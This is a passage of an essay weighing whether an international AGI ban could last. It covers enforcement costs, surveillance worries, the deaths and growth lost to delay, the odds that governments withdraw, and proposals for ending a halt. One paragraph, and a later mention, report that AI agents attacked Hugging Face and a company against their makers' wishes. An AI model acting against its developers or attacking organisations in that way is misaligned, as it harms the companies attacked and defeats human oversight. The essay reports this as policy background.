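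Barnett thinks this would be a bad outcome. He thinks a halt of more than a few decades would probably require a world police state, because training AGI will become cheap. In 2023 he put the cost of 10²⁴ FLOP, one estimate of what a human-level system might need, at around $1 million. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945. If an international ban made chips eleven times as expensive, falling prices would cancel the increase in 7 to 10 years, after about three and a half halvings. After that, he says, people all over the world could train such systems despite the ban.

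This calculation assumes that engineers keep improving chips at the old rate during the ban, but the draft treaty would forbid much of that work. Barnett would reply that better algorithms also lower the cost, and that stopping work on algorithms means policing what people normally regard as free speech.

Jeffrey Heninger draws a very different conclusion from his work on nuclear power. America started and finished no new reactor in the 45 years after 1978 because regulators had made the industry unprofitable. Someone told of this in 1978 might have guessed that the cause would be a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a dictatorship, but everything outside the industry carried on. Heninger thinks AI development could stop in the same way. Innovation tends to depend on a few places with the right people, money and institutions, and when regulation breaks up one of these clusters, the work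 often doesn't move elsewhere. He also thinks it is much easier to stop people from inventing something than to stop them from copying it. Algorithms would improve far more slowly once investors and talented researchers had left.

Barnett and Heninger disagree less than they seem to. Both think that ordinary regulation could hold a technology back for decades. Heninger says his precedents, which last about 50 years, are useful for judging a 100-year halt but much less so for a 1,000-year one. They mainly disagree about how cheap AGI will become. A regulator can hold AGI back if it always takes a large data centre, but Barnett is probably right that ordinary regulation would fail if AGI ends up running on a home computer.

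### The surveillance objection

Bostrom described a general form of this worry in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been good or mixed, but one may be black, which stands for a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. His example is a world in which anyone could have made a nuclear bomb at home from common materials. Among billions of people, someone would want to use such a bomb, and police mostly act after a crime. Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless people become much better at stopping individuals before they act and at governing the world as a whole.

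To show what stopping everyone might involve, Bostrom imagines a "freedom tag" that every citizen must wear around the neck. Its cameras and microphones send a constant feed to a computer, and officers look at anything suspicious. Barnett quotes the passage as a warning. Bostrom does not recommend building the system now, and he knows a tyrant could use it.

How much of this an AGI ban would need depends on how cheap AGI becomes to build. Hodak's "exhaustive surveillance state" seems accurate only if people could build AGI on widely owned equipment, because inspectors would then have to watch nearly everyone.

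The draft treaty's main answer to the charge of authoritarianism is that its rules would affect few people, but Scher's warning that governments could misuse these powers still applies. The treaty wouldn't create a world government in any ordinary sense, but it provides for attacks on data centres in countries that never joined, which comes close to Barnett's fear that governments would have to go to war with those that refuse.

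Barnett adds that the damage could outlast the ban. Germany reunified in 1990, but voters in the east, which had four decades of communist rule, still differ from voters in the west. People who had lived under close surveillance for 50 years might not trust one another again when it ended.

I think two replies have some force. The first is that AGI would make surveillance cheaper, because a government would no longer need human officers to watch the screens, so a world without a ban could end up with less privacy than a world with one. The second comes from Heninger, who doubts that a police state would be good at keeping a ban in force. An institution can last for centuries only if each new generation is persuaded that it is worth keeping, and one that people merely fear may fall as soon as the ruling class stops believing in it.

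In 2023 Barnett also thought the case for a catastrophe too abstract to justify such measures, and pointed to how well GPT-4 behaved. That part of his essay is much less convincing now, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were real systems acting against their makers' wishes. But they killed nobody, and a reader can accept that the danger is no longer abstract and still think it doesn't justify a police state.

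### What would wear a ban down

The cost of a ban grows every year it lasts. Suppose an economy grows by 2 per cent a year with the ban and would grow by 3 per cent without it. After ten years, incomes would be about 10 per cent higher without the ban, a difference people may hardly notice. After fifty years, they would be 63 per cent higher. A country that abandoned the ban would gain even more if the others kept it.

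Lost cures may matter more than lost income. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Under a ban, many families would believe they had lost someone to a disease that AGI could have cured. About 60 million people die each year. If AGI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay means 6 million more deaths. If the delay also lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by one percentage point, it saves an expected 80 million of the 8 billion people now alive, which is more than it loses as long as it lasts less than about 13 years. That limit falls to under three years if AGI would prevent half of all deaths, and rises to 133 years if AGI would prevent a tenth of deaths and the delay lowers the risk by ten points.

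This calculation includes only people alive today. Bostrom once argued that if we count everyone who might ever live, a one-percentage-point reduction in the risk of extinction could justify a delay of more than ten million years. Barnett objects that this treats living people as replaceable and assumes that our distant descendants would build an equally good civilisation however long they waited. Voters seldom consider effects millions of years away, so a government that wanted to keep a ban for a century would have to convince them that the danger was large.

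Suspicion can end a ban even if nobody cheats. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year of a false alarm, caused perhaps by a misread satellite picture or a lying informant, and that one in five false alarms leads a major power to withdraw. That adds 1 percentage point to the yearly chance that the ban ends, as much as a weak inspection system might add.

A new leader might also withdraw, since the draft treaty allows a country to leave with a year's notice. Over 50 years the United States might have eight presidents and China five leaders. If each of the 13 had a 5 per cent chance of withdrawing, the probability that none would is 0.95¹³, or 51 per cent. If each had a 10 per cent chance, it would be 25 per cent.

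The first of these figures works out at about a 1.3 per cent chance of withdrawal each year. In the earlier example of secret projects, moderately good inspection left a 0.4 per cent chance of a breach each year. At those rates, the chance that withdrawal comes before a breach is 1.3 ÷ 1.7, or about three in four. Better satellites would not make withdrawal less likely, yet most writing on AI treaties discusses verification far more than whether the fourth or fifth president to inherit a treaty would keep it.

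People also forget the danger over time, and they forget it faster if the ban works. People who support a ban in 2026 have read about AI agents attacking a company, but by 2070 most voters would know about the attack only from school. They would have grown up with a costly rule against a disaster that never happened, and some politician would surely tell them that it would never have happened even without the ban.

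### What would hold it in place

If Congress banned superintelligence, opponents would need both chambers and the president to repeal the ban, so the obstacles that make an American ban unlikely today would then protect it. A treaty that one leader can leave gives weaker protection, unless domestic law in the main countries keeps the ban in force after the treaty ends.

Stigma may do more than law to keep a ban in force. Human cloning has stayed rare partly because hardly any scientist wants to be known for it. AI research now brings wealth and admiration, so a ban would have to make it disreputable. The resignations and open letters of 2026 are a start, but most researchers have stayed in the field.

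Closing the industry would remove the people with the strongest interest in repeal. After 20 years without frontier training, few companies would be left to lobby for repeal, and few engineers would remember how to train frontier models. Hendrycks, however, would let companies keep selling access to existing models, and the draft treaty lets owners keep their chips. These more moderate proposals make a ban easier to adopt, but they leave a rich industry that would gain from ending it.

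A disaster would probably do more than anything else to keep a ban in force, if people agreed that AI had caused it. Germany decided to phase out nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in Japan. But Ord's experience with Covid suggests that unity after a disaster can be brief.

Some supporters would have no reason to lift the ban even if AI became safe. Barnett expects people who fear for their jobs, or who like things as they are, to take over a pause that others began for safety. He means this as a criticism, but for anyone who wants AGI never to arrive, it is one of the better reasons for hope.

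### When the halt would end

Most of the people who want a halt have said what should end it.

| Proposal | What it would restrict | What would end the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's statement | Superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable, and strong public support |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Large training runs and related research | Superintelligence becomes safe to build |
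| Lifland | AI that threatens human survival | High confidence in how to build it safely |
| Plan A | The pace of AI progress | Superintelligence arrives in 2040 under joint control |
| Sanders and Casar: pause | Other advanced AI | A working federal system of review |
| Sanders and Casar: ban | Superintelligence | A new act of Congress |
| OpenAI | How far superintelligence exceeds people | Enough safeguards at each successive threshold |
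| Amodei | Use of a new model to improve the next | 60 to 90 days pass, unless a regulator adds more |

Only Sanders and Casar propose a prohibition with no condition for lifting it. The others want more time, from a few months to several decades, and expect or at least allow for somebody to build superintelligence afterwards. OpenAI's leaders say they would rather never build it than lose control of it, but that is only their fallback.

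Some of these conditions may be impossible to meet. If "broad scientific consensus" means that nine experts in ten agree, a stubborn minority of 11 per cent could keep the ban in place for good. A halt could also prevent the research needed to end it. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have been of little use because the models of that time were too simple for researchers to learn from them how to control stronger ones. He compares the attempt to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn far more from today's models. But if they learned all they could from those and still did not know how to make superintelligence safe, they might need a more capable model, which the halt would forbid them to train.

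A demanding condition for lifting a halt could therefore turn it into a permanent ban that its supporters never wanted. If researchers met an easier condition after 30 years, governments would lift the halt and somebody would build AGI with official approval. People who believe that AGI is inevitable would then have been right, even though nobody had violated the halt and it had served its purpose.
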